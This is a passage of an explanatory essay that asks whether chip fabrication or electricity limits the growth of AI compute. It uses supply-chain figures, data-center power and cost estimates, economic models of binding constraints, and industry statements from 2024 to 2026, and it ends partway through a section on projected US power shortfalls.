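# Chip fabrication versus electricity as the limit on the growth of AI compute

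## What must be in place before an AI chip can run?

AI compute is the capacity to do the calculations that train AI models on data and those that run the finished models whenever somebody uses them, which the industry calls inference. Most of it sits in data centers, buildings that hold thousands of specialized processors, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those processors. Companies have roughly doubled the power capacity of their AI data centers each year, and since 2024 executives and analysts have argued about what keeps them from going faster. Some say the limit is chips, which a small number of factories make, and others say it is electricity.

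### From wafer to substation

An AI chip starts in a fab, a factory that makes many chips at once on a silicon disc called a wafer. TSMC of Taiwan usually owns the fabs that make the most advanced processors, known as leading-edge logic. The fab's machines coat the wafer with a chemical that reacts to light, shine light onto it through a stencil, add or strip away material, and then repeat the process. A wafer of TSMC's 3-nanometer generation needs about 70 stencils, according to Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip supply chain, in the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

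A processor also needs memory fast enough to keep up with it. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips made in other companies' fabs, chiefly those of SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. By Patel's figures, a data center full of Rubin processors, Nvidia's newest, uses nearly three times as many memory wafers as logic wafers. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, then joins the processor and memory into one unit.

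The packaged units go into servers, and the servers into racks the size of a fridge. In June 2026, analysts at the brokerage Bernstein drew up a parts list for one of Nvidia's Rubin racks. 卜 describes the list in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The rack holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip), 36 ordinary processors, storage, switches, cables and cooling, and its rated power is 220 kilowatts. Patel estimates that technicians have to pull out around 15 percent of the chips in Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell, after installing them. Some of these only need plugging back in, and others go back to the manufacturer. Some cloud companies take six months to get their GPUs working.

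The racks need a powered shell, a finished building with electricity and cooling. Cooling is a large part of the work, since nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. In the usual arrangement, liquid runs through metal plates against the hot parts and passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI.

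The last requirement is electricity. A power plant generates it, transmission lines carry it at high voltage, and a substation near the site steps the voltage down. Equipment in the building then converts it to the direct current that the racks use. Some developers avoid the wait for lines and substations by using their own power plant at the data center, which is called behind-the-meter generation. Sites with all this in place are scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), such a site differs from an empty parcel of land in having a large power connection, completed interconnection work, permits, equipment and an established construction pipeline.

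These pieces take very different times to make, and if any one is late, the others sit idle. Patel says a fab takes two to three years and a data center less than a year, with Amazon's fastest taking eight months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a longer time for the largest sites, at under two years from empty land to operation.

### What a gigawatt measures

Wafers, memory stacks, buildings and power lines have no natural unit in common, so the industry has settled on the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts. Every chip has a rated power, roughly the most it can draw for long stretches, so any batch of chips corresponds to a number of watts. Engineers already size buildings, cooling and grid connections in watts. Bernstein calculates that if 78 percent of a site's electricity reaches the racks, one gigawatt feeds about 3,557 racks of 220 kilowatts each, or some 256,000 GPUs at 72 per rack.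 AI companies now describe their own size in gigawatts. According to Patel, OpenAI went from 0.6 GW to 2 GW during 2025.

The amount of computing that a gigawatt can power depends on the chips. Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers, with estimates based on satellite images and permits. It expresses each site's computing capacity as the equivalent number of H100s, an older Nvidia chip. In late November 2026, the site that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle had 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment and the capacity of 818,000 H100s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which uses different chips, had a fifth less power (824 MW) but a quarter more computing capacity (1,019,000 H100s).

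Power, the rate at which energy is used, is also easy to confuse with energy itself. Drawing one gigawatt (GW) continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. The consultancy Gartner (2026) gives figures of 104 GW and 447 TWh for the world's data centers, AI or not, in 2025, and forecasts 132 GW and 565 TWh for 2026. Drawing 104 GW all year would have used 911 TWh, so by these figures the average draw in 2025 was about half the peak. The substation, cooling and generators have to be large enough for the peak, so a region can have plenty of energy over the year and still be unable to connect a new data center.

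Gigawatt figures for data centers can measure different loads. Patel's refer to critical IT capacity, the power available to the computing equipment, and Patel adds 20 to 30 percent for cooling and conversion losses to get the total load of the site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT capacity by about 1.2 for the giant cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others. IT capacity also includes power for servers, memory and networking. Epoch AI found that GPUs account for only about 40 percent of a site's total power.

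Power plants also produce less than their nameplate capacity, which is their theoretical maximum output. Patel notes that PJM, which runs the grid in parts of the American Midwest and Northeast, plans for about 20 percent more capacity than it expects to need and counts its turbines at about 90 percent of nameplate to allow for maintenance and breakdowns. For wind, the figure might be 15 percent. Epoch AI estimates that data centers use, on average, 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. For a campus with 1 GW of critical IT capacity, these ratios work out roughly as follows.

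| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Rated power of the AI chips | 0.5 GW |
| Critical IT capacity | 1 GW |
| Total site load at peak | 1.2 to 1.3 GW |
| Generating capacity, with a 20 percent reserve | about 1.5 GW |
| Average draw over a year | 0.7 to 1 GW |

Capacity announcements seldom specify which measure of power they use. OpenAI published its capacity in gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets the figure as most likely meaning IT power. If that interpretation is wrong, the implied number of chips would change by a fifth or more.

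### How much there is, and how fast it grows

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips needed about 30 GW at the end of 2025, as much as New York State uses at its peak. It multiplied the number of chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei by each chip's rated power, then multiplied the total by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building. The figure is therefore the total power the sites would draw if all the chips ran at once at full power. Because it is based on sales, it includes any chips still in a warehouse waiting for a building, so it does not show whether electricity is limiting how many chips can run.

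Growth since then has been fast, though its size is uncertain. Ostrovsky wrote in July 2026 that data-center power requirements were roughly doubling every year, which would bring the total to about 60 GW by the end of 2026. Patel expected about 20 GW of new critical IT capacity in the United States alone during 2026, or some 25 GW of site load, which fits a doubling fairly well. Epoch AI's database suggests a somewhat lower total. Its 99 sites had 15.7 GW of IT capacity and 20.4 GW of site load in late November. In September, with 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. If that share still held in November and also applied to power, the world total would be around 46 GW. Either assumption could be wrong, and Epoch AI's estimate for a single site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80 percent of the time, so the 46 GW and 60 GW estimates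 don't really conflict.

In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, counted over 23 GW of data-center IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025. Arnold expected the 14 largest listed operators to spend close to $750 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025.

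Single sites have grown faster than the total. The record for IT power at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which is growth by a factor of about 2.3 a year. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis held the record in late November 2026, at 1,246 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, or grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The ratio of the two yearly factors is about 1.4, which agrees with Epoch AI's separate finding that AI hardware gains about 40 percent a year in energy efficiency.

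Whether the ten-month pace can last is less clear. Starting from 1,246 MW, that pace would produce a site of about 4 GW by the spring of 2028. The largest site Epoch AI found under construction for that date, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.3 GW. A developer can still go from bare land to operation in that time, so a larger site may yet be added, but work on it would have to start soon.

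### What a gigawatt costs

Patel put the cost of building a gigawatt of AI capacity at roughly $50 billion in March 2026, and two later sources use the same figure. In August, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) used it to price SpaceX's plan to add 6 to 8 GW or more in a single year. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the same number for a complete site, with land, electricity supply, construction, computing, storage and cooling, as reported in EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*. These sources offer only limited support for the estimate, because Ontiveros and colleagues write for Patel's own firm and Huang's company sells the most expensive part of the site.

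Bernstein's estimate is more useful because it adds up the costs of the parts. At $9.1 million each, the racks for a gigawatt cost $32.3 billion, and land, buildings, power equipment and cooling add about $15 billion. The total is $47.3 billion, up from $40.5 billion for the Blackwell generation. More expensive memory is a large part of a rack's price, and Bernstein assumes that HBM will roughly triple in price by 2027. Bernstein's gigawatt is the load of the whole site, while Patel's is critical IT capacity. Per gigawatt of critical IT capacity, the same costs come to about $60 billion.

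Actual loans also suggest that $50 billion per gigawatt is a sensible round number, though it may be somewhat low. By Epoch AI's tally, five projects borrowed $15.2 billion to house Anthropic's chips in 1.43 GW of critical IT capacity, or a little under $11 billion per gigawatt. A separate $34.5 billion of debt pays for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and the systems around them. Together, the loans come to about $45 billion per gigawatt, not counting any money the developers put in.

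Rent is harder to estimate. Patel's working figure was roughly $10 billion a year for a gigawatt, and the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, used $10 to 13 billion. Prices were already rising at the time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* records that a one-year contract for an H100 went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. By October 2026 Huang was speaking of $40 billion a year per gigawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared that figure with what data-center companies disclose and found that it matches deals of three to six months, while contracts of five years or longer cost between a quarter and just under half as much, or $10 billion to nearly $20 billion. The March range of $10 to 13 billion still describes the cheaper long contracts, but a buyer who wanted a gigawatt at short notice in the autumn had to pay three or four times as much.

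Bernstein spreads the cost of construction over six years, at $7.9 billion a year, and adds $1.3 billion a year for electricity at a rather high 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. An annual rent of $10 billion would barely cover the owner's costs, while $40 billion would pay back the whole site in a little over a year.

Rents like that are a sign that something is scarce, but they don't show what. In March 2026 Patel said it was chips. In June a Gartner analyst, Linglan Wang, said that the availability of power was now the constraint on AI capacity. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* describes the limit moving from data centers in 2025 to chips in early 2026 and then, by the middle of the year, toward financing. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading AI companies. Some of these claims may be true of different places or months. AI compute requires both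 chips and powered buildings, so the question is which of the two limits growth, where, and for how long.

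## What does it mean to say that one input is the binding limit?

Economists call an input a binding constraint if a little more of it would raise output while every other input stays the same. The definition is easiest to apply when two inputs work only in fixed proportions. Suppose that a chip needs a set amount of power and can do nothing with more or less. If "1 GW of chips" means enough chips to use 1 GW of critical IT capacity, servers and networking included, then the amount of compute is the smaller of two numbers:

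compute = min(chips, powered capacity)

Economists use the same function for other pairs of inputs. *Is the Electricity Sector a Weak Link in Development?* (Colmer, Lagakos and Shu, 2024) applies it to a country's power plants and power lines, because electricity that the lines can't carry is of no use.

### One scarce input

Suppose that AI companies own 20 GW of chips but only 15 GW of powered shells, so 5 GW of chips sit idle. Another gigawatt of powered shells would add a gigawatt of compute by putting idle chips to work, while another gigawatt of chips would add none. If the companies instead had 15 GW of chips and 20 GW of shells, another gigawatt of chips would add a gigawatt of compute, and more shells would add none.

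The shadow price of a limited input is the value of the extra output from one more unit of it. In the case with idle chips, the shadow price of power is one gigawatt of compute per gigawatt, and the shadow price of chips is zero. If a gigawatt of compute rents for $10 billion a year, which was Patel's working figure, another gigawatt of powered shells would bring in that much, less running costs, because the companies have already paid for the chips. This would hold for the first 5 GW of new shells, after which the idle chips would run out and the shadow price of power would drop to zero.

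*Duality*, a textbook chapter by Van Roy and Mason, describes a company that makes cars and trucks with four kinds of capacity: metal stamping, engine assembly, car assembly and truck assembly. The most profitable plan is to make about 20,400 cars and 6,500 trucks, for a profit of $77.3 million. This plan uses all the stamping and engine capacity, but only about 90 percent of the car assembly capacity and 43 percent of the truck assembly capacity. One more percentage point of stamping capacity would add $681,000 to profit, and one more point of engine capacity would add $92,000. The chapter describes these amounts as the most the company should pay for the extra capacity. More car or truck assembly capacity would add nothing to profit, because the company isn't using all it has.

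Stamping and engines both limit this company because it makes two products that need them in different proportions. Which inputs are limits also depends on how much capacity the company adds. If engine capacity alone grew by about a third, the truck line would be full, and any more engine capacity would be worth nothing.

The rule behind these zeros is complementary slackness, a theorem from linear programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with problems like the car factory. In the best plan, any input with some left over has a shadow price of zero. *Linear Programming Notes VI* points out that the reverse doesn't hold, because an input can be in full use and still have a shadow price of zero. This happens when companies own exactly 15 GW of chips and 15 GW of shells. Adding a gigawatt of either one alone adds no compute, although losing a gigawatt of either one reduces compute by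 a full gigawatt. So neither full data centers nor sold-out chip factories are enough to show which input is the limit, since both would occur if the two inputs were in balance.

### When one input can partly replace another

Fixed proportions are only an approximation. Companies that are short of power can run their chips at lower power, which gives more computing per watt, and companies that are short of chips can keep old, inefficient ones in service. Economists describe partial substitution of this sort with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For chips K and powered capacity P, both in gigawatts, a simple version is:

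C = (½K^r + ½P^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

C is compute, measured by the gigawatts of chips that would produce it at full power. Because each input has a weight of one half, 10 GW of chips and 10 GW of power give 10 GW of compute. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is 0.3, a 10 percent rise in the price of power relative to chips leads buyers to use about 3 percent less power per chip. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the min function. At σ = 1, compute is the square root of K times P.

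With 20 GW of chips and 15 GW of power, the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Compute | Gain per extra GW of power | Gain per extra GW of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 15.0 GW | 1.00 GW | 0 |
| 0.1 | 16.1 GW | 1.00 GW | 0.06 GW |
| 0.3 | 16.9 GW | 0.75 GW | 0.29 GW |
| 1 | 17.3 GW | 0.58 GW | 0.43 GW |

If chips and power can substitute for each other at all, both have a positive shadow price, so both are scarce at once and "the bottleneck" is a matter of degree. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, another gigawatt of power is worth 2.6 times as much as another gigawatt of chips, but more chips would still help. The claims that power is the bottleneck and that the world needs more chips could therefore both be true.

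The 0.3 comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), which uses it for the tasks that make up the American economy. Jones and Tonetti base it on estimates of how easily machines replace workers, so it's only an illustration for chips and power. The true figure for those could be nearer to zero over a few months, when companies are limited to their existing chips and buildings, and higher over several years, when engineers can design new ones.

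Jones and Tonetti call production with an elasticity below one a system of "weak links". Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, had already used the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. When the elasticity is below one, even an unlimited supply of one input gives only a limited output if the other is fixed. In the example with 15 GW of power and an elasticity of 0.3, no number of chips could produce more than about 20 GW of compute. Jones and Tonetti leave out the weights of one half, so in their version output is always lower than the scarcest input.

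*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that weak links earn high returns because they are the source of scarcity. One example it gives is the machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the patterns on advanced chips. If the owners of chips and power each earned the value of what their last gigawatt added, the owners of the 15 GW of power would receive about two thirds of the income in the 0.3 case. An input's share of income can also fall as the input becomes plentiful. Jones and Tonetti point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously, which they see as a sign of an elasticity below one.

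But an input can be essential without being scarce. Colmer and colleagues built a model of 100 countries in which other inputs are poor substitutes for electricity. They raised the productivity of each country's electricity sector to the level of the world's best, a 45 percent improvement in the average country. In the poorer half of countries, long-run GDP per person rose by only about 1.7 percent on average. When they repeated the exercise with each country starting from 5 percent of its actual electricity productivity, a 45 percent improvement nearly doubled GDP per person in the average developing country. Electricity was equally essential in both exercises, and only the starting amount differed.

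They also found that a fall in electricity productivity does much more harm than a rise does good. Similarly, in the CES example, if companies have 20 GW of chips and 20 GW of power, losing 5 GW of power reduces compute by 3.1 GW, while gaining 5 GW adds only 2.0 GW. With fixed proportions, the loss is 5 GW and the gain is zero. So a blackout that stops a data center shows that the data center needs electricity, but it is weak evidence that more electricity would lead to more compute.

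Cost also matters when a company decides what to buy next. By Bernstein's figures, the racks for a gigawatt cost about twice as much as the rest of the site. In the 0.3 case, a dollar spent on powered shells would therefore add five to six times as much compute as a dollar spent on chips. Even with the two inputs in balance, a dollar spent on shells would add about twice as much. This gives companies a reason to keep some spare room in their buildings, which is cheap, and to avoid having spare chips.

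### Why the limit moves

A company can usually get more of a scarce input if it waits. *The Shadow Value*, an economics textbook chapter, starts with a firm that can't change its amount of machinery in the short run. The value of one more machine to the firm is the price of the extra output minus the cost of the machine. This value is positive if the firm has too few machines and zero if it has the number that earns the most profit. It can be negative if the firm has too many and can't sell them, like a company with 5 GW of idle chips.

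A positive gap gives investors a reason to build more of the scarce input. As they do, the shortage eases and the next input becomes the limit. In *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017) similarly describe successful countries as finding the constraint that binds at the time, dealing with it, and moving on to the next.

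How fast this happens depends on how quickly each input grows. Suppose again that companies have 20 GW of chips and 15 GW of powered shells, with fixed proportions. Chips grow by 60 percent a year, and shells double every year. After one year there are 32 GW of chips and 30 GW of shells, so power is still the limit. After two years there are 51 GW of chips and 60 GW of shells, so chips are the limit and 9 GW of shells stand empty. Compute doubles in the first year, grows by about 70 percent in the second, and grows by 60 percent a year from then on. In the long run, compute grows only as fast as the slower-growing input, even if that input was plentiful at the start.

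Lead times, the waits between ordering capacity and using it, make these swings larger. The largest data centers take nearly two years to build, so a developer in the example who starts work because shells are scarce could finish just as they become plentiful. This can happen even without foolish forecasts, when many developers see the same high rents and don't know how many others have started building.

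Which input is the binding limit depends on the period in question. Over the next few months, nearly everything is fixed, and the limit is whichever input is short among what companies have already ordered. Fabs take longer to build than data centers, so if chips and data centers were both short today, the chip shortage would last longer. Over five years, companies can build fabs, data centers and power plants, and the limit is whichever is hardest to expand.

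A shortage lasts only if something stops high profits from leading to enough new supply, such as a single supplier, a law, or a natural resource that is running out. Otherwise, investors tend to expand complementary inputs together. Colmer and colleagues find that power plant capacity and power line capacity are almost perfectly correlated across countries. A particular power plant can still wait years for a line, but a whole country rarely ends up with far too much of one and too little of the other.

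Some of the disagreement about AI compute may come from people talking about different periods. A data-center developer who can't get a grid connection this year and an analyst who expects a shortage of fabs in 2029 don't contradict each other. A claim that electricity or chips are "the" limit therefore means very little without a date.

### A large cost, a scarce input and a slow one

People arguing about the limit often mix up three claims about an input: that it is a large share of the cost, that it is scarce, and that its supply is slow to expand. Each can be true without the others.

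An input's share of cost depends on how much of it a project uses and what each unit costs. Racks make up about two thirds of Bernstein's estimate for a gigawatt site, and they would make up about as much if Nvidia had a large stock of unsold chips. Electricity is about a seventh of Bernstein's yearly cost, and it would still be a small share in a region that had no more to sell. A change in an input's share is useful evidence of scarcity, because scarce inputs get more expensive. A rise in memory's share of spending, for example, could mean that memory is short, but it could also mean that each processor now needs more of it.

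Scarcity depends on how much there is of an input compared with the others, so even a cheap part can be scarce. If a site is waiting for cables that make up a thousandth of its total cost, the cables are the binding constraint until they arrive. That constraint may be brief, since the cables could arrive next week.

An input is slow to expand if new capacity has a long lead time, or if its suppliers can increase output by only a little each year. This slowness matters once existing capacity is full. A fab takes years to build, but the owner of a half-empty fab can raise output much sooner. In the example with growing stocks, chips are the slow input from the beginning, but power is the scarce input for more than a year.

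There is good evidence that chip factories and power lines are both slow to build. Showing that either one is holding back AI compute now also requires evidence that it is scarce.

### How to tell which input binds

Nobody can observe a shadow price directly. Development economists have worked on a similar problem since the mid-2000s, when Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco proposed growth diagnostics, a method for finding what holds back a country's growth. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) gives advice on using the method, and several of its tests also work for AI compute.

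One test of whether an input is the binding limit is its price. According to Growth Lab, a research group at Harvard, a binding constraint is usually in short supply and therefore expensive. A high price alone is weak evidence, because the input may be expensive to make. The gap between the price and the cost of production is more informative. If a supplier sells something for several times what it costs to make, buyers want more than they can get, or the supplier has little competition. Nvidia could earn a large profit on each chip because of limited competition, even in a year when chips were plentiful. A gap that suddenly grows is better evidence of a shortage, since market power seldom changes that fast.

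McCulloch and Zileviciute reviewed 55 country studies that used growth diagnostics, and more than 40 percent of them named electricity as a binding constraint. High electricity prices tended to go with poor and unreliable supply, but they did not necessarily mean that electricity was binding. Low prices do not necessarily mean that an input isn't binding, either. The encyclopedia entry *Shadow Prices* notes that shadow prices often equal market prices but sometimes differ from them. Utilities usually charge regulated rates, so a kilowatt-hour can stay cheap while a new connection is worth billions of dollars to a data-center company.

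Another test is whether the other input sits idle. By complementary slackness, if chips are idle for lack of a powered building, more chips would add no computing capacity for now. This is why reports of chips in warehouses matter so much in the argument about electricity. Idle chips are stronger evidence of an electricity limit than empty buildings are of a chip limit, because chips cost more and companies have less reason to keep spares.

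It still matters why the chips are idle. Kornai (1979), in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, distinguishes three limits on a producer: its physical resources, the demand for its product, and its budget. A company may leave chips idle because it has too few customers or because it ran out of money to finish a building. Running out of money would support SemiAnalysis' view that financing had become the limit by the middle of 2026. Some chips are idle only because technicians are still installing or repairing them.

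Queues are evidence of a shortage when the price can't rise enough to match supply with demand. If a utility charges every customer the same rate, a shortage of connections appears as a waiting list. The list can exaggerate the shortage, because joining is often cheap and a developer may request power at several sites but intend to build at only one. Growth can also cause queues. McCulloch and Zileviciute point out that a country's economic growth raises its demand for electricity and so makes shortages worse. Tanzania's economy grew by more than 7 percent a year for several years, although only 24 percent of its people had electricity. Similarly, AI compute can grow very fast while there is a long queue for power. The queue shows that more connections would speed up growth only if the companies in it already have the chips or could get them.

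The amount that buyers pay to skip the queue is harder to fake. Colmer and colleagues note that firms in many developing countries generate their own power, at considerably higher cost, because the public supply is unreliable. Power must be worth at least that much to them. The same reasoning applies to a data-center company that builds its own power plant rather than wait for the grid, or to a company that pays extra for chips that arrive early. Such payments give a minimum for the shadow price but not a maximum, since the buyer might have been willing to pay more.

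Rodrik (2013) adds a test in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*. If an input is scarce, activities that need a lot of it should do worse than those that need little. The World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes Hausmann's example that most of the few animals that thrive in the Sahara are camels and hardly any are hippopotamuses, so water probably limits animal life there. For AI compute, an electricity shortage should favor chips that do more computing per watt and places with spare power. A chip shortage should favor companies with early orders and keep old chips valuable even if they use a lot of electricity.

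Rodrik also warns that something constant can't explain a change. Power lines took years to build long before 2024, so slow construction alone doesn't explain why AI companies began to complain about electricity that year. Something else must have changed, such as the size of the sites or the supply of chips.

The clearest evidence comes from cases where the supply of one input changes for unrelated reasons, which Rodrik recommends using to tell competing explanations apart. Suppose a new fab opens and many more chips reach the market. If chips are the limit, compute should grow and its rental price should fall. If power is the limit, the new chips should pile up, the rental price of compute should barely change, and companies should bid up the price of sites that already have electricity.

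## Did electricity overtake chips as the limit between 2024 and 2026?

Powered buildings probably became scarcer than chips for the largest American buyers late in 2025, but chips were probably scarcer again by the spring of 2026. Most of the evidence is statements by people who buy, sell or finance chips or powered buildings, so the date of each statement and the speaker's interests matter as much as what was said.

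### Packaging shortages and a forecast about power

The first shortages of the AI boom were in the chip supply chain. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from August 2024, still named advanced packaging and HBM as the inputs holding back AI chip production.

Epoch AI focused on 2030, when it expected electricity to be the first limit. For each input, it estimated the largest training run, measured in arithmetic operations, that one developer could carry out by then if that input were the only limit. GPT-4, the OpenAI model from 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

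| Only limit | What one developer might have by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at several American sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

If past growth continued, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations and need about 6 GW. Epoch AI's central estimate was that the best-supplied American company could get 8 GW across several sites, only a little more than the run would need. But chip factories could probably supply a run more than four times as large. The ranges for power and chips mostly overlap, so power was only more likely than chips to be the tighter limit. Epoch AI also compared the electricity available in one country with chips from factories around the world, which makes electricity look scarcer than it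 would if developers could build anywhere.

The power estimate turned out to be much too low. Epoch AI relied on forecasts that the capacity of all American data centers would grow by about 15 percent a year, which would raise AI's part from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. Patel expected 20 GW of new capacity in the United States in 2026 alone. Epoch AI had allowed for something like this, writing that a company willing to pay for new power stations could get far more electricity if it planned three to five years ahead.

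Power lines had always taken years to build, but electricity came up as a possible limit in 2024 because planned AI data centers had become much larger. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 MW, an ordinary load for a large data center. By the summer of 2024, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which two utilities were trying to limit to 300 MW, and journalists were reporting plans by OpenAI and Microsoft for a campus of up to 5 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, had no reason to play down demand for electricity, but said that a site for 5 GW would be hard to find, though sites for 1 GW existed.

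In 2024, chips were the limit on AI compute, because packaging and memory restricted the number of finished processors. Warnings about electricity that year were mostly about sites not yet built.

### The chips that Microsoft couldn't plug in

The best-known claim that electricity had overtaken chips comes from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. On the podcast *Bg2 Pod*, host Brad Gerstner asked Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman whether they agreed with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that there was no chance of a compute glut in the next two to three years. Nadella answered that the biggest issue was power. He said a company could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and that this was Microsoft's problem at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* gives the exchange at length, and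 an investor's blog post, Tunguz's *What if we run out of capacity*, dates it to October 2025.

Idle chips are strong evidence that something other than chip supply is the limit. If Microsoft had chips that it couldn't install, more chips would not have increased the compute it could use.

But Nadella was describing a narrower problem than a shortage of electricity. He said the difficulty was "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power", and that Microsoft lacked "warm shells", the industry's other name for powered shells. A shell can be late because the region's power plants have no output to spare, but also because of a transmission line, a transformer, a permit or a shortage of electricians, none of which new power plants would fix. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* describes the problem as a lack of suitable data centers with enough power and water. Gillett (2026), in *What's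 really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to deliver it to them.

Three of Amazon's new data centers in Oregon stood idle because the local utility refused to connect them to the grid, according to Blockworks, a financial news site. This case is closer to a true electricity shortage than Microsoft's, in which the company had chips but no buildings to put them in, since a utility may refuse a connection because it lacks either generation or power lines.

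Nadella gave no number of chips, so the stock could have been a few weeks' deliveries or much more. He was also answering a question about a glut. Chips also pile up when a company has too few customers, and a company that sells compute would rather blame the power supply. Later prices support Nadella's account, however. According to SemiAnalysis, H100 rental prices rose 38 percent between October 2025 and March 2026, which would have been very unlikely if there had been too few customers.

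For Microsoft, and probably for other large American buyers, the binding limit in late 2025 was powered shells, meaning data center buildings with electricity already connected. In 2026, SemiAnalysis also named data centers as the limit for 2025. Neither source shows that the United States was short of power plants.

### Silicon again in early 2026

Within a few months, the complaints were about several inputs at once. In February 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, cited "power, land, supply chain constraints" (quoted by Tunguz). On 12 March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the industry was "now firmly in the silicon shortage phase", after earlier periods when packaging and data-center power had been constraints. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of both chip supply and data-center construction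 and so gains from attention to either shortage.

Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3-nanometer lines at more than 100 percent of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. They expected AI to take nearly 60 percent of the lines' output that year and 86 percent in 2027. They said the giant cloud companies would have spent more on AI if fabs could have made enough advanced logic and memory.

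TSMC's packaging plans are more informative than sold-out fabs, which are weak evidence on their own. TSMC planned its CoWoS capacity around the supply of wafers, since packaging lines without wafers would earn nothing. Because TSMC sees every order, its decision to limit packaging is good evidence that wafers had become scarcer than packaging, but it doesn't show whether wafers were scarcer than data center buildings.

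The rents for old chips don't settle that comparison either. Chiam and colleagues found that on-demand prices were still rising for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, although it was almost two generations old. When they asked the smaller cloud companies they knew, none had even a small cluster available. The owners had bought those chips long before, so their income rose while their costs barely changed, which points to a shortage. But customers rent chips already installed in powered buildings, so a shortage of either chips or powered buildings would raise the rent.

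How owners use old chips is better evidence of which input is short. If power is the limit, an owner gains by replacing H100s with newer chips that do far more computing per watt, whereas if chips are the limit, the owner keeps both running. Bryant (2026), in the October Bloomberg column *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports that BloombergNEF saw such replacement as a way to fill some of the gap until new sites are finished. In March, by contrast, customers were paying more for H100s that were already installed. The higher prices fit a chip shortage somewhat better, though owners couldn't have removed chips that they had already rented out.

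By the summer, memory was the main complaint. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* reports that Amazon raised its planned spending for 2026 by $20 billion, to about $220 billion, because of memory prices. On the earnings call, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon was still on track to double its 2025 power capacity by the end of 2027. Amazon had customers waiting, with an order backlog of $496 billion, about 2.5 times as much as a year earlier.

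That comparison has limits. Jassy was speaking to investors, and being on track only means Amazon was getting the power it had planned for, which may have been less than it wanted. Amazon also seems to have dealt with the memory shortage by paying more rather than building less. A shortage can mostly raise costs for a rich buyer while poorer buyers go without.

Chips, including their memory, were probably the limit for the industry as a whole from about February to July 2026. Confidence in this should be moderate, because Patel works for the same firm as Chiam and colleagues, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems, and Gartner's Linglan Wang still named power as the limit in June.

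### How large is the power shortfall?

One day after the SemiAnalysis article, Fortune published a Morgan Stanley estimate that the United States would be short of power for its data centers through 2028. The bank has published several such estimates, and they differ by a factor of five.

The method is a subtraction. Morgan Stanley forecasts how many AI chips companies will sell, works out the power needed to run them, and subtracts the power it expects to be available:

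shortfall = power needed by forecast chip sales − expected supply of power

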